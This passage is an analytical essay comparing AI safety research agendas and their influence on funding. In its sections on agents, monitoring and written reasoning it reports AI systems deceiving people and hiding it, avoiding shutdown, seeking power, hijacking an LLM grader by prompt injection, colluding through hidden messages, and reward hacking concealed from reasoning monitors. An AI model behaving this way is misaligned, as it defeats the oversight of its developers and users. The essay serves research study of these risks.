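| Scientific understanding | Several agents | Systems that are safe alone may be unsafe together |
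| Scientific understanding | Safety and performance | Developers don't know which trade-offs they can avoid |
| Development and deployment | Pretraining | Imitating web text produces misaligned models |
| Development and deployment | Finetuning | Later training often hides unwanted abilities without removing them |
| Development and deployment | Evaluations | Results are confounded and biased |
| Development and deployment | Interpretability | Explanations may not match what the model does |
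| Development and deployment | Jailbreaks and prompt injections | Hostile text can override a model's instructions |
| Development and deployment | Poisoning and backdoors | Attackers may plant behaviour through the training data |
| Sociotechnical | Values | It is unclear which values a model should have |
| Sociotechnical | Misuse | Useful abilities also help criminals and armies |
| Sociotechnical | Trustworthiness | Models are biased and inconsistent, and people rely on them too much |
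| Sociotechnical | Economic effects | Job losses and inequality could be severe |
| Sociotechnical | Governance | Institutions and concrete proposals are lacking |

Some of these problems could hardly arise without language models. In an indirect prompt injection, for example, an attacker puts instructions in a web page or document for a model to read and follow. Other problems, such as job losses, can result from almost any new technology. The sorting principle also changes partway down the table. The first two groups divide technical work into understanding models and improving the methods for building them, while the sociotechnical challenges are sorted by the fields of expertise they need, such as law, economics and philosophy.

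### Alignment, safety and assurance

Anwar and colleagues count a system as aligned if it is trying to behave as some person intends. For simplicity, they take that person to be the language model's developer. An aligned system can still fail if it lacks the ability to do what the developer wants, and it can be dangerous if the developer wants something harmful.

Defining alignment by the developer's intentions settles some cases that the survey by Ji and colleagues left unclear. If the developer intends a model to refuse to help with fraud but it helps anyway, it is misaligned, whatever the user wants. But a bank that builds its chatbot on another company's model does not count as the developer. Anwar and colleagues call it a jailbreak when a customer gets around the developer's restrictions, and a direct prompt injection when the customer gets around the bank's.

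Foundational Challenges calls a system safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms. This depends on how people use the system as well as on the model. The paper states that its definition does not consider intentional harm. Its agenda is nevertheless broader than the definition, because one of the eighteen challenges is misuse, including cyberattacks, surveillance and biological weapons.

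Assurance is any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned. The evidence can come from tests, explanations of the model's behaviour, responsible practice by the developer, or scientific understanding. This definition helps explain why scientific understanding has the largest group of challenges. Anwar and colleagues compare language models to bridges, aircraft and nuclear reactors, which engineers could hardly certify without knowing the physics. The comparison is fair. Engineers have also allowed large safety margins where their theory was poor, but nobody knows what a safety margin for a language model would be.

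### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from its prompt without changing its parameters, the numbers set in training. Anwar and colleagues mention that Gemini 1.5, a Google model, learned to translate English into Kalamang from teaching material in the prompt. A person might need several weeks to do the same.

In-context learning is a safety problem because a developer tests the model before release, but the model keeps learning from each prompt it gets afterwards. A prompt could bring out a dangerous ability that the tests missed. One type of jailbreak works by filling the prompt with many examples.

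One explanation is that the model learned many patterns in training, and the prompt determines which ones it applies. This accounts fairly well for learning from worked examples, but it does not yet cover learning from feedback during a conversation or learning a really new task.

The other explanation is that the model has learned a learning procedure. Suppose a prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks which number goes with 3. A simple procedure would assume that the second number is *w* times the first, start from *w* = 0, and keep changing *w* to reduce the error. In gradient descent, the size of each change depends on how steeply the error is falling. If the error is half the sum of the squared mistakes and the step size is 0.1, the rule is:

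new *w* = *w* − 0.1 × (5*w* − 10)

The value of *w* goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2, so the answer for 3 approaches 6. A model might carry out steps like these in successive layers, keeping the current value of *w* in its internal activity. Anwar and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer (the kind of network used for most language models) with 2L layers can simulate L steps of gradient descent on a small neural network, so 48 layers are enough for 24 steps.

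The proof shows that such a procedure is possible, and experiments on simple problems suggest that transformers learn procedures like it. It was unclear whether models trained on ordinary text also learn them. Researchers disagreed even about linear regression, the type of problem in the example, because some had evidence for a faster procedure related to Newton's method.

Anwar and colleagues call this learned procedure mesa-optimization, a term that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019. Researchers can therefore test a version of an old worry about advanced AI on a small transformer, though this version is much less alarming. The internal objective in the example is to fit two pairs of numbers, and it lasts only as long as the prompt. Deceptive alignment would require an objective that persists through changes to the model's parameters. Evidence that transformers do regression internally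 is therefore weak evidence that they could scheme against their developers. The older concern now depends mainly on which internal objectives a transformer can optimise for, which Anwar and colleagues identify as a key unknown.

A separate theoretical result, more directly relevant to safety, shows that a fairly small transformer with fixed parameters can approximate any continuous function given the right prompt. If real models were like this, no amount of safety training could rule out jailbreaks. However, the proof relies on hand-set parameters and unrealistically long prompts, so developers cannot yet conclude much from it about their own models.

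The challenge ends with eight research questions. Four are about whether either explanation can cover everything models learn from prompts, how this learning differs from ordinary training, which procedures transformers can carry out, and which simplified problems would be realistic enough to study. The other four are about what a prompt can make a model do, what interpretability can contribute, which features of the training text produce the ability to learn from prompts, and how developers could strengthen or weaken that ability. The agenda's website omits the question about what prompts can make models do and lists only the other seven.

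Most of these could be dissertation topics. For the question about training text, a student could create several artificial text collections, with words spread evenly in some and clustered in others, train a small model on each, and see which models learn from prompts. The result would not by itself make anyone safer, and Anwar and colleagues admit that turning such findings into practical recommendations will take further work. A student who followed the strict rule against capabilities externalities might avoid the topic, since finding ways to weaken in-context learning may also reveal ways to strengthen it.

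### Deception and power-seeking as behaviour to measure

Several other old worries appear under the challenge about agents. One is negative side effects, such as the cleaning robot knocking over the vase. With language models, this problem arises because people give agents goals in ordinary language and forget to mention what should stay unchanged. Someone who asks an agent to free up disk space may not think to tell it to keep the family photographs. Anwar and colleagues suggest adapting older remedies from reinforcement learning, such as having the agent ask when it is unsure.

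One short subsection covers deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, and attributes them to the pursuit of goals. Its evidence comes from existing models. Agents built on language models sought power in text-based adventure games. Models trained with reinforcement learning showed a greater tendency to avoid shutdown. An agent based on GPT-4 deceived people because this made its task easier, then tried to hide what it had done, although the researchers had told it that the behaviour was illegal.

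These findings made the subject acceptable under a rule against speculation, but they also changed it slightly. The GPT-4 agent deceived people to complete a task someone had given it, whereas Hubinger and colleagues worried about a model that deceives its developers to protect its own goal. The research questions are how to measure such behaviour, whether particular training examples cause it, and how to change the training to reduce it. A researcher could answer all three for the GPT-4 agent and still not know whether a model had a hidden goal.

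The agenda's discussion of monitoring is closer to the original worry. A misaligned agent that expects a penalty has a reason to evade the monitor, and an agent that keeps learning may find out how the monitor works. In one experiment that hinted at this, researchers trained a model on texts that explained prompt injection, then gave it a task and told it that another language model would score the result. Instead of doing the task, the model tried to hijack the scorer. Anwar and colleagues concluded that developers should design monitors as if the monitored system were an adversary.

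"Foundational Challenges" also considers steganography, hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. Two agents might use it to coordinate without their monitor noticing. In one study, agents began to do this without any direct incentive, and even when their instructions forbade it, possibly because hidden messages helped them do better at their joint task. If the message is hidden well enough, even a more capable monitor will miss it unless it has the key.

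Anwar and colleagues wrote that people mainly used language models for search and chat, and that this limited the risks. That was reasonable in early 2024, but the attacks on real computer systems that Lindsey cited have since made it outdated.

### Tests that err in both directions

The challenge about evaluations lists reasons to distrust test results. Some, though not all, make models look less capable than they are. GPT-4, for example, scored 53.9% on a set of mathematics problems with ordinary prompts, but 84.3% with special prompting and a tool for running code. Nobody can guarantee that a given prompt is the best one, so a low score does not conclusively prove that a model lacks an ability.

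Models can also look better than they are because they may have seen the test questions in training. On two websites with programming and mathematics problems, GPT-4 did better on the more popular questions, but only on those published before its training data ended. Popular questions are more likely to have been copied around the web, so memorization is the obvious explanation. Keeping such copies out of the training data is difficult. When one researcher excluded the original sources of a well-known test, contamination fell by only 1.5%.

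Safety tests are also weak because developers train models to pass them. ChatGPT seemed free of stereotypes in simple tests but showed them clearly when researchers told it to play a character. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers more often in languages with little training text, while most testing is in English. Grading isn't fully reliable either. Language models that grade answers tend to prefer long answers and their own, and some of the people paid to grade answers have used language models to do the work.

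The thirteen research questions closely follow these weaknesses. One is how to detect a test question that reached the training data as a paraphrase or translation, which a search for identical text would miss. Another is how to find faults in a model whose developers have trained it to hide them.

The last two questions are about scalable oversight, which was one of five main problems in 2016 and is here the last of seven subsections on evaluation. Anwar and colleagues define it as evaluation that still works once models reach broadly human-level performance. Placing it under evaluation makes some sense, because debate and similar proposals often depend on human judges, whose biases also affect ordinary tests. But many of the proposals are meant to train models as well as assess them, and none of the agenda's eighteen headings indicates that supervising very capable systems is a problem.

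In this subsection, Foundational Challenges criticises most of the proposals for leaving out important technical details. Many rely on dividing a hard task into parts that people can check, but most real tasks don't divide cleanly. Suppose an assistant writes a plan for reorganising a hospital. People could check the budget, staffing and legal position separately and approve all three, yet the plan might fail because the new rota requires nurses to be in two buildings at once. One of the subsection's questions is therefore whether any method of dividing up tasks works across different kinds of task.

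Anwar and colleagues also raise the problem of how an overseer should respond when a well-supervised system does something that looks wrong. Either the system has failed or it has detected something the overseer missed. Experiments can't settle what the overseer should do, which is partly a question about authority, and somebody has to decide it beforehand.

### Whose values to encode

*Foundational Challenges* takes the developer's intentions for granted until its first sociotechnical challenge, where it considers which values, and whose, a model should have.

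Part of the difficulty is finding out what people value. For example, someone trying to give up gambling might ask a chatbot for tonight's football odds. The literal instruction is to give the odds. If the chatbot offered two answers, the person would probably choose the one with the odds, so their revealed preference is also for the odds. But their stated preference, which they have told friends, is to stop, and they might also want to stop if they knew exactly how much they had lost. A moral principle against exploiting addiction would support a refusal, or at least a question. Anwar and colleagues list all these sources of information, along with inferred intentions and social norms. They observe that developers mostly use revealed preferences, and suspect this is because comparisons of answers are convenient for training.

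Foundational Challenges calls such influences lotteries, after an argument that some research ideas succeed because they suit the available hardware. Developers often say they want models to be helpful, harmless and honest, but in practice they concentrate on the first two because honesty takes more resources to evaluate. Methods that make money sooner may also win out over others, since the companies using them can hire more people and buy more computing power. This account is plausible but mostly a hypothesis, and the paper proposes research to measure how much these pressures matter.

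Values also conflict, both between groups and within one person. One proposal is to rank the principles and follow the higher one. The ranking has to come from somewhere, and Anwar and colleagues recommend social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. A well-known difficulty in that field shows why this is hard. Imagine three equally large groups of users with these rankings:

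| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty |
| B | Harmlessness | Honesty | Helpfulness |
| C | Honesty | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |

Groups A and C put helpfulness above harmlessness, A and B put harmlessness above honesty, and B and C put honesty above helpfulness. Every ranking of the three principles therefore goes against a two-thirds majority on at least one pair. A developer can still choose a ranking, but can't justify it simply by saying that most users want it.

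In practice, a small group of people has made such choices. Anwar and colleagues cite evidence that models answer psychological tests most like people from rich Western democracies, and that GPT-3 was closer to dominant American views on gun control than to those of other countries. They support wider participation but warn against consultations that only look inclusive. They also leave open whether values are the right framework, because talk of aligning a model's values can imply a technical fix for what may be a political problem. Someone could build a model with admirable values and still use it to control other people.

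The questions here are less self-contained than those about prompts. One is whether a medical assistant should have different values from an educational one. A philosopher could argue well for an answer, but a developer would have no obvious way to tell whether it was right. Anwar and colleagues partly accept this, saying that sociotechnical work needs qualitative judgement and that the position of the person judging matters.

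### What the agenda leaves out

Anwar and colleagues called their agenda comprehensive but not exhaustive. They left out agent foundations, provable safety and cooperative AI. The selection rule probably excluded agent foundations, because a theory of idealised agents is hard to state as a problem about current language models.

Provable safety would give mathematical guarantees about what a system can do. The agenda comes closest to this in a passage on models that solve problems by writing programs, which formal tools can check. But somebody must first translate the problem into a precise specification, and the ambiguity of ordinary language can cause mistakes that limit the value of proving that the program follows it.

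Foundational Challenges partly covers cooperative AI. One of its eighteen challenges concerns multiple agents, including social dilemmas, in which choices that are sensible for each agent leave all of them worse off. It also includes the question of whether existing research on cooperation applies to language models. That research usually assumes agents with explicit objectives, while a language model has none written down and shares many human biases.

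Anwar and colleagues insist that every language model is a sociotechnical system, and acknowledge that a separate sociotechnical chapter understates how connected the issues are. If a criminal jailbreaks a model to write convincing fraudulent emails, the jailbreak belongs in one chapter and the fraud in another. The agenda encourages readers to pick the sections that suit them, so a student could spend three years studying the jailbreak without asking how much the model helped the criminal.

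"Foundational Challenges" also aimed to show that academics could still contribute when companies had the largest models. Its questions about prompts support this, because many of them need only theory or small models. Its questions about evaluation support it less well because, as the paper points out, the most capable models were available only as an online service, which greatly limits what outsiders can test.

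### The warning about written reasoning

In its challenge about interpretability, *Foundational Challenges* warns that the reasoning many language models write out before they answer may not show how they reached the answer. It cites experiments in which models often argued for a wrong answer after a user suggested it was correct, without mentioning the suggestion. In other experiments, researchers edited a model's reasoning and the final answer sometimes stayed the same, so the reasoning could not have determined it.

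Foundational Challenges also raises concerns about training models against such evidence. A method for detecting bad behaviour may stop working once a model is rewarded for passing it, because the behaviour can continue after its signs disappear. Two of the paper's research questions follow from this: when developers should worry about using an interpretability method as a training target, and whether supervising a model's reasoning makes that reasoning more or less faithful.

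In October 2026 Google described a case that fits the warning closely. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

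A rough calculation shows how misleading the written reasoning had become. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the total rose to 126, in line with the features of the solutions. Silent hacks would have increased from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the number of hacks rose.

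Google also examined a comparable run after the reasoning was hidden from whatever applied the penalty. The model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the change, rather than training in general. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* describes a precedent, an earlier OpenAI paper in which models rewarded for hacking and penalized for reasoning about it openly learned to hack in ways that their monitors missed.

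The evidence supports Anwar and colleagues' warning about using written reasoning as a training target. It only partly answers their question about supervising reasoning, because penalizing a model for admitting to a shortcut is different from rewarding each correct step in a proof. The figures also don't show why the model stopped mentioning its shortcuts. It may have learned to conceal them, or they may have become so habitual that it no longer needed to work them out in writing. Either would defeat a monitor that reads the reasoning, but only the first would resemble deception.

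Some models may be capable of concealment. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant test did not yet exist. Google responded to the training run by keeping penalties away from written reasoning. That is sensible, but it protects the reasoning only from direct pressure. Anwar and colleagues had also asked whether training on human approval could teach models to leave out whatever people would dislike, and a developer could train on approval without grading the reasoning itself.

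## The same problems placed on every map

The table below shows where ten problems appear in the four maps that have numbered sections: the list of misalignments by Kenton and colleagues, the roadmap by Hendrycks and colleagues, the February 2024 version of the RICE survey by Ji and colleagues, and the eighteen challenges by Anwar and colleagues. "Top" means that the problem is one of the map's top-level categories, "own" that it has its own section, and "part" that it appears only inside another section. The numbers are section numbers.

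| Problem | Misalignments, 2021 | ML safety, 2021 | RICE survey, 2023 | Eighteen challenges, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Part (3.1.5) | Part (3.3.2) | Top (1.2.2, 4.2) | Own (3.4) |
| Deception by a trained model | Own (5.1) | Part (3.3.2, 4.3) | Part (1.1.2) | Part (2.5.3) |
| Learned optimization | Part (3.1.4) | Part (4.2) | Part (1.1.2) | Part (2.1.2) |
| Scalable oversight | Part (3.1.5) | Part (4.3) | Own (2.4) | Part (3.3.7) |
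| Jailbreaks | Absent | Part (3.3.2) | Part (1.2.2) | Own (3.5) |
| Cybersecurity | Absent | Own (5.1) | Part (1.2.3) | Part (4.2.2) |
| Failures among several AI systems | Absent | Part (5) | Part (3.3.2) | Own (2.6) |
| Whose values to encode | Part (3.1.1) | Part (4.1) | Part (1.2.3) | Own (4.1) |
| Economic disruption | Absent (set aside in 3.3) | Part (4.3) | Part (1.1.1) | Own (4.4) |
| Agent foundations | Absent | Absent | Part (1.2.1) | Absent (set aside in 5.1) |

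Several cells could change under a different rule. Here, a problem has its own section if its heading has a two-part number, such as 3.4, because all four maps set out most of their problems at that level. A problem counts as "part" of a section if its heading has a three-part number, such as 3.3.7, or if it falls under a broader heading. One sentence is enough for "part" if it presents the problem as a risk or as something to work on. A problem that is only cited or described as out of scope counts as absent. If a problem appears in several places, the most prominent one determines its classification. The survey has two sets of top-level categories, its objectives and its pillars, and both count.

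The most debatable cell is the one for whose values to encode in the survey. Ethicality is one of the survey's four objectives, which might justify "top". But that objective requires a system to respect society's values and doesn't specify which values those are. Ji and colleagues address that question only later, when they discuss the boundaries of alignment.

Only nine of the forty cells are "top" or "own", and interpretability is the only problem that is central on more than one map. These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement, because the ten problems include many on which the maps differ. Coping with unfamiliar inputs, which is not among the ten, would be central on three of the four maps. The counts would also change if headings with three-part numbers were treated as sections. Five more cells would become central, three of them in the 2024 column, and learned optimization, now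 central on none of the maps, would be central on two.

### The problems that moved furthest

In 2021, Hendrycks and his coauthors mentioned tools for inspecting models only as a way to find unexpected dangerous abilities. One of their suggestions was to predict what a model can do from its weights, without running it. Ji and colleagues made interpretability a named objective in 2023 because they thought an aligned system should be open to understanding. Anwar and colleagues made it a full challenge in 2024 because the existing tools were poor. Most of the eleven subsections in their section describe a weakness, such as tests that overestimate how reliable a method is. A prominent heading can therefore mean either that a line of research is essential or that its methods work poorly.

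Cybersecurity moved in the other direction. The 2021 roadmap treats it mainly as a job for AI, which could detect intruders and find and repair flaws in code. Hendrycks and his coauthors wanted this because AI systems run alongside ordinary software, so an attacker might take over a well-behaved system through an insecure program. They also foresaw that a model trained for hacking could sharply reduce the skill an attacker needs. The two later maps put cybersecurity under malicious use, so the heading now mainly covers attacks and no longer includes defensive tools.

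The two approaches can conflict. Hendrycks and his coauthors recommended techniques that are "clearly defensive", but their list includes detecting vulnerabilities in code, which helps whoever does it first, whether attacker or defender.

Governance is not in the table because it is a response to problems more than a problem itself, but its place in the taxonomies changed as much as any problem's did. The 2021 roadmap describes policy work as integral to safe deployment but leaves it aside because most readers would be technical researchers. It adds that tools to help regulators audit AI companies might one day belong in systemic safety. Governance is one of four pillars in the survey. In the 2024 agenda, it is one of the five challenges that are not fully technical, and it accounts for 34 of the numbered research questions.

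Governance returned to the map partly as technical research. Some of those 34 questions are political, such as whether governments should slow AI down. Others are technical and close to the 2021 aside about auditing. One is how to verify that a developer trained a model only on the data it declared. Another is whether developers could spread a training run over many separate machines to escape proposed regulation of AI through the supply of computing power.

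In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and the stock market briefly lost about a trillion dollars. Three of the taxonomies cite the crash, each under a different problem. Hendrycks and his coauthors put it under robustness, as an example of a rare, extreme event. Ji and colleagues use it as an example of failed cooperation between AI systems. Anwar and colleagues cite it under governance, in a discussion of who should be responsible when automated agents cause harm. The first placement suggests testing each program on extreme markets, the second training programs to cooperate, and the third changing the law. All three remedies are reasonable, and a regulator would probably want them all.

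### Three divisions in one paper

Maps may differ because their authors wrote for different readers, used different units to divide the field, or wrote at different times. Most pairs of maps differ in all three ways, which makes the causes hard to separate. The unit of division is the easiest to isolate because Hendrycks and Mazeika offered three divisions in a single paper, which keeps the readers and the date the same.

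Their main division is the four areas of the 2021 roadmap, which sort research by what it does about a hazard. They also suggest that a large share of safety research could instead be divided into AI security, transparency and machine ethics. AI security helps models cope with adversaries, transparency helps people understand models, and machine ethics aims to build systems that behave well. This second division makes interpretability one of three main categories. Jailbreaks fit easily under AI security, but using AI to improve leaders' decisions has no obvious place, and neither do extreme events that no adversary caused.

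They also sorted risks by scale, from a single AI system to the organisation that runs it and then to society. This scheme includes problems that the other two divisions tend to hide, such as alarm fatigue, where operators get so many warnings that they stop paying attention. An arms race between countries belongs at the level of society. Deception and hidden abilities, which take up much of the alignment literature, would both fall under the single system.

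The two DeepMind lists of 2021, which share four authors, provide a second, less clean test. Only the list of harms covers job losses. The other list covers designers' mistakes, and it was always likely to exclude job losses because they can happen even when a designer specifies everything correctly.

*AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (Chua, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides safety concerns among training data, the model, prompts, alignment and scale. Prompts have their own top-level category because they are a component of the system, and this category includes both jailbreaks and the guardrails meant to stop them. In the RICE survey, jailbreaks are only part of a section. Scalable oversight comes under scale.

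Chua and colleagues also compared their work with other reviews. They described *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* as an in-depth study of ethical challenges, and said their own work traced each risk to its technical origin, which would show where to intervene. They complained that much existing research was too broad, citing existential risk and government policy among their examples. The complaint makes sense for an engineer, who can change the training data but not the law. It is a less persuasive criticism of the other reviews, because economic disruption doesn't originate in any of the five components.

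Sorting problems by origin also requires knowing where they come from. Chua and colleagues attributed false statements to the model, classifying them as hallucination. Kenton and colleagues traced them largely to errors in web text, although both causes can contribute to the same false statement.

### The same four areas for different readers

The best test of how audience affects a taxonomy is to compare the 2021 roadmap with Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 version. The two have the same lead author and the same four areas, and appeared less than a year apart, but the roadmap addresses machine learning researchers in general and the later version addresses people who want to analyse existential risk.

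The descriptions changed more than the structure. In 2021, alignment meant building models that represent and safely pursue hard-to-specify human values. In 2022, it meant making systems less hazardous, with power-seeking, dishonesty and dangerous goals as the examples. Power-seeking had appeared only in the last sentence of the 2021 section on alignment, as something that sometimes emerges unintentionally. No development in AI during those months required the greater emphasis, so the change of readers is the most likely explanation.

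At least one problem, honesty, moved from one area to another. In 2021 it was classed under monitoring, because people can supervise a model more easily if it reports what it believes. In 2022 it was classed under alignment, because dishonesty was treated as a hazard in the model itself. The research is much the same in either case, but the first description is probably more useful to a company running a chatbot, while someone worried about a system that plots against its makers would choose the second.

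Intended audience only partly explains why some maps omit agent foundations. The topic is missing from both maps that address machine learning researchers, the 2021 roadmap and the 2024 agenda, which suggests that it was thought too abstract for these readers. But it is also missing from the twelve main problems that Hendrycks and Woodside listed in 2022 for the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers were far more likely to have heard of it. They wanted problems suited to experiments on existing systems, and a theory of idealised agents is not suited to such experiments, whatever the audience.

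### What changed with time

The effect of date alone would be clearest if the same people wrote the same kind of map for the same readers, several years apart. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the 2021 roadmap come close. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both papers, which present problems for machine learning researchers to work on. Hendrycks and his coauthors described the roadmap as a revised and expanded collection, written with five years of hindsight.

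The clearest effect of those five years is the section on abilities that emerge unexpectedly in large models. GPT-3 had learned some arithmetic as it grew, although nobody had tried to teach it. After one image generator was released, users discovered that adding the words "generated by Unreal Engine", the name of a video-game program, produced much better pictures. In 2016 designers usually knew roughly what a model could do, so there was little reason to treat this as a problem.

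The additions on cybersecurity and leaders' decisions, by contrast, come from the newer roadmap's wider scope. Computers were already insecure in 2016, but Amodei and colleagues knowingly left security out.

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Zachary Kenton, Iason Gabriel and three coauthors compare these two papers and emphasise where each draws the boundary of safety. They say the 2016 paper concentrates on alignment and robustness, while the 2021 paper also includes monitoring and systemic effects. This is accurate, though close to what Hendrycks and his coauthors had already written about their own paper. The comparison also leaves out the point about date, because it mentions unexpected abilities only as one item under monitoring.

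The comparison slightly misstates the 2021 roadmap's alignment category, describing it as making sure that a system's goals match what its designers intended. The roadmap refers to human values, and warns that the companies setting a system's goals may not pursue the public interest. A system that faithfully serves a harmful company is therefore aligned under the comparison's definition but not under the roadmap's. A reader who knew the roadmap only through this comparison would misunderstand its position on whose values to encode, one of the ten problems in the table.

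The effect of a taxonomy's date is clearest for jailbreaks. The 2021 paper's section on adversaries is about people who disguise malware or alter copyrighted images to get past a detector. The closest the paper comes to jailbreaks is a remark elsewhere that future models might explain how to build a bomb if carefully prompted. By 2024, millions of people were using chatbots that developers had trained to refuse such requests, and Anwar and colleagues could describe specific weaknesses, such as the lack of a robust way for a language model to prioritize its developer's instructions over other text in its input.

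Most of the other sections that are new in the 2024 column cover topics that researchers had already written about by the end of 2021. Critch and Krueger wrote at length about settings with several AI systems in 2020. Kenton and colleagues asked whose wants a system should serve in March 2021, and DeepMind's other list included economic harms by December 2021.

The table suggests that publication date generally explains little of the difference between maps. If "top" and "own" count as one level, the 2021 roadmap and the RICE survey differ on four of the ten problems, although the survey's first version came out two years later. The survey's February 2024 version and the April 2024 agenda differ on six. The two 2021 maps, about six months apart, differ on five. If date were the main cause, the maps closest in time should agree most, but the two that agree most were published two years apart.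 Ten problems are too few for statistics, however. The list of misalignments does differ more from the two later maps, on eight problems and seven, but much of that is due to its narrow scope, as it omits half of the ten problems.

Each taxonomy's unit of division and the exclusions that follow from it therefore seem to explain most of the placements. Publication date explains a few important ones, especially that of jailbreaks. The intended audience mostly affects which examples come first and how alarming they sound.

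### Opposite advice and identical advice

When two maps place a problem differently, the difference is only in wording if researchers using either map would do the same work. Suppose a student finds a way to make better use of people's comparisons of answers, which makes a model noticeably better at summarising documents, answering questions and writing code.

The RICE survey classes this as alignment research. Learning from feedback is its first pillar, and Ji and colleagues call it the starting point of forward alignment. They discuss many weaknesses in the method but treat these as reasons to improve it. Hendrycks and Mazeika name the same three tasks when they warn that learning from users' preferences can make a model more capable in general. They note that advertising, search and translation systems already learn from users' choices, and would prefer the student to work on more lasting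 values.

Agreeing on definitions would not remove this disagreement. The student can test part of it by checking whether the model also improves at tasks the raters never saw. The rest depends on whether faster progress in AI is harmful, which no test of the model can show. The student's project would fit both maps if it collected judgements about cruelty or fairness instead of judgements about summaries, because Ji and colleagues also include machine ethics in learning from feedback.

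There is a milder conflict with the 2024 agenda. Anwar and colleagues would like methods that make a model both safer and better at its work, since developers would have no reason to refuse them. Under the more cautious version of the rule in Hendrycks and Mazeika, safety researchers should avoid general gains in ability. The two positions are compatible if a method improves the model at only one task, but few improvements to language models are that narrow.

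Deception, by contrast, is classified differently in the two papers but explained in much the same way. Kenton and colleagues give it its own section, while Hendrycks and his coauthors, in their 2021 roadmap, split it between hidden functionality and flawed objectives. Both trace it to the system's objective. Kenton and colleagues define deception by the benefit a misleading signal brings the system, without requiring intention. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect it to arise because it helps a system win approval, and explicitly not out of malice. Both papers call for better ways to detect deception and suggest debate or something close to it, so a student following either one could end up running the same experiment.

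Identical marks can be misleading too. Learned optimization is marked "part" in all four columns, but the four papers treat it differently. Kenton and colleagues mean a trained model whose own goal departs from the training goal in new conditions, and mention inspecting the model's internals as a possible remedy. Hendrycks and his coauthors mean subsystems that put their own goals first, and suggest training agents to behave morally in realistic environments. Ji and colleagues treat it as a feature that makes other failures worse. Anwar and colleagues mean a learning procedure that runs inside the model as it reads a prompt, and want to know which tasks it can handle. Students who took the topic from different columns could end up working on problems with little in common.

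## What the maps did to funding

People write agenda maps partly to attract money to the problems on them, so grant calls are an obvious place to look for their influence. But a call can resemble a map because the funder borrowed from it or because both documents drew on the same earlier work.

Shared wording is better evidence of borrowing than shared topics. By 2021 so many people were writing about interpretability that a funder could have listed it without reading any map, but two writers seldom produce the same unusual sentence by chance. It also helps to find someone who worked on both documents. The map has to have appeared early enough to affect the call, and funders may settle their categories months before they publish them. The hardest part is giving a plausible account of what the funder would have done without the map, since nobody can rerun the decision.

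### NSF's call and the 2021 roadmap

The best case for influence is the US National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme (2023), which offered $20 million for research on the safety of systems that contain machine learning, in fields such as medicine, finance and robotics. The foundation's partners were Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and Good Ventures, a closely connected foundation. A commenter accused Leech's 2023 inventory of overlooking these grants.

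Parts of the call are very close to "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety":

| The paper, 2021 | The call, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Systems are "rapidly increasing in size" | Systems "rapidly increase in size" |
| They "are acquiring new capabilities" | They "acquire new capabilities" |
| They are "increasingly deployed in high-stakes settings" | They "are deployed in high-stakes settings" |
| The field should look "beyond just accuracy, speed, and scalability" | Safety takes "more than improving accuracy, efficiency, and scalability" |
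| Developers train and test systems "pointwise" | Researchers evaluate systems "pointwise" |

The first three pairs come from the opening sentence of each document, in the same order. The fourth comes from the paper's conclusion and the call's second sentence. Testing a system "pointwise" means checking it on a set of individual cases, an approach both documents criticize for its limited coverage. Any one match could be a coincidence, but all five together leave little doubt that whoever drafted the call had the paper, or a text based on it, to hand.

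The dates fit too. According to *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, an announcement on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, the call followed a year of negotiations. Those negotiations therefore began around early 2022, a few months after the paper appeared.

The evidence about people is weaker. Hendrycks had fellowships from both NSF and Open Philanthropy when he wrote the paper, but a fellowship doesn't give a student any say in a funder's programmes. The announcement describes the call in terms of "capabilities externalities", the phrase Hendrycks and Mazeika used in 2022, so whoever wrote it knew that work. The call does not name its drafters.

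The announcement describes Open Philanthropy's support as "essential to creating this opportunity". Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, a quarter of the total. It was already funding safety research under its own headings, so it might have persuaded NSF to run some kind of safety programme even without the paper, though probably with a different description. Most likely, the money led to the programme and the map supplied much of its framing. Open Philanthropy had also supported the map's lead author, so it was not quite a new funder persuaded by the map.

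NSF's funding was large for the field. One commenter compared it with an estimate that worldwide spending on AI safety in 2020 was $10 million to $50 million. The two figures are not directly comparable, because NSF split its money between two rounds and let some projects run for four years.

### What NSF kept and what it left out

NSF kept the paper's concern with extreme events and with monitoring released systems for hazards and odd behaviour. It invited work on inspecting a model's internal logic to find behaviour that outside testing would miss, similar to the search for hidden functions that the paper proposed. In the call, NSF also warned about systems that report unjustified confidence in unfamiliar conditions, or that competently achieve the wrong objective. The paper's example of the second problem is a digital assistant that can book a flight with a credit card but picks the wrong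 destination.

NSF also refused proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better scores on standard measures, such as accuracy. The announcement presented this as a ban on research with high capabilities externalities. A commenter objected that the sentence excludes only work that makes a system safer by making it more competent. A project that improved a model's awareness of its own situation might still qualify, as might a tool for understanding models that proved more useful for building them than for making them safe. The commenter was right, because NSF's test is about how a project improves safety, while the rule in Hendrycks and Mazeika is about the project's other effects.

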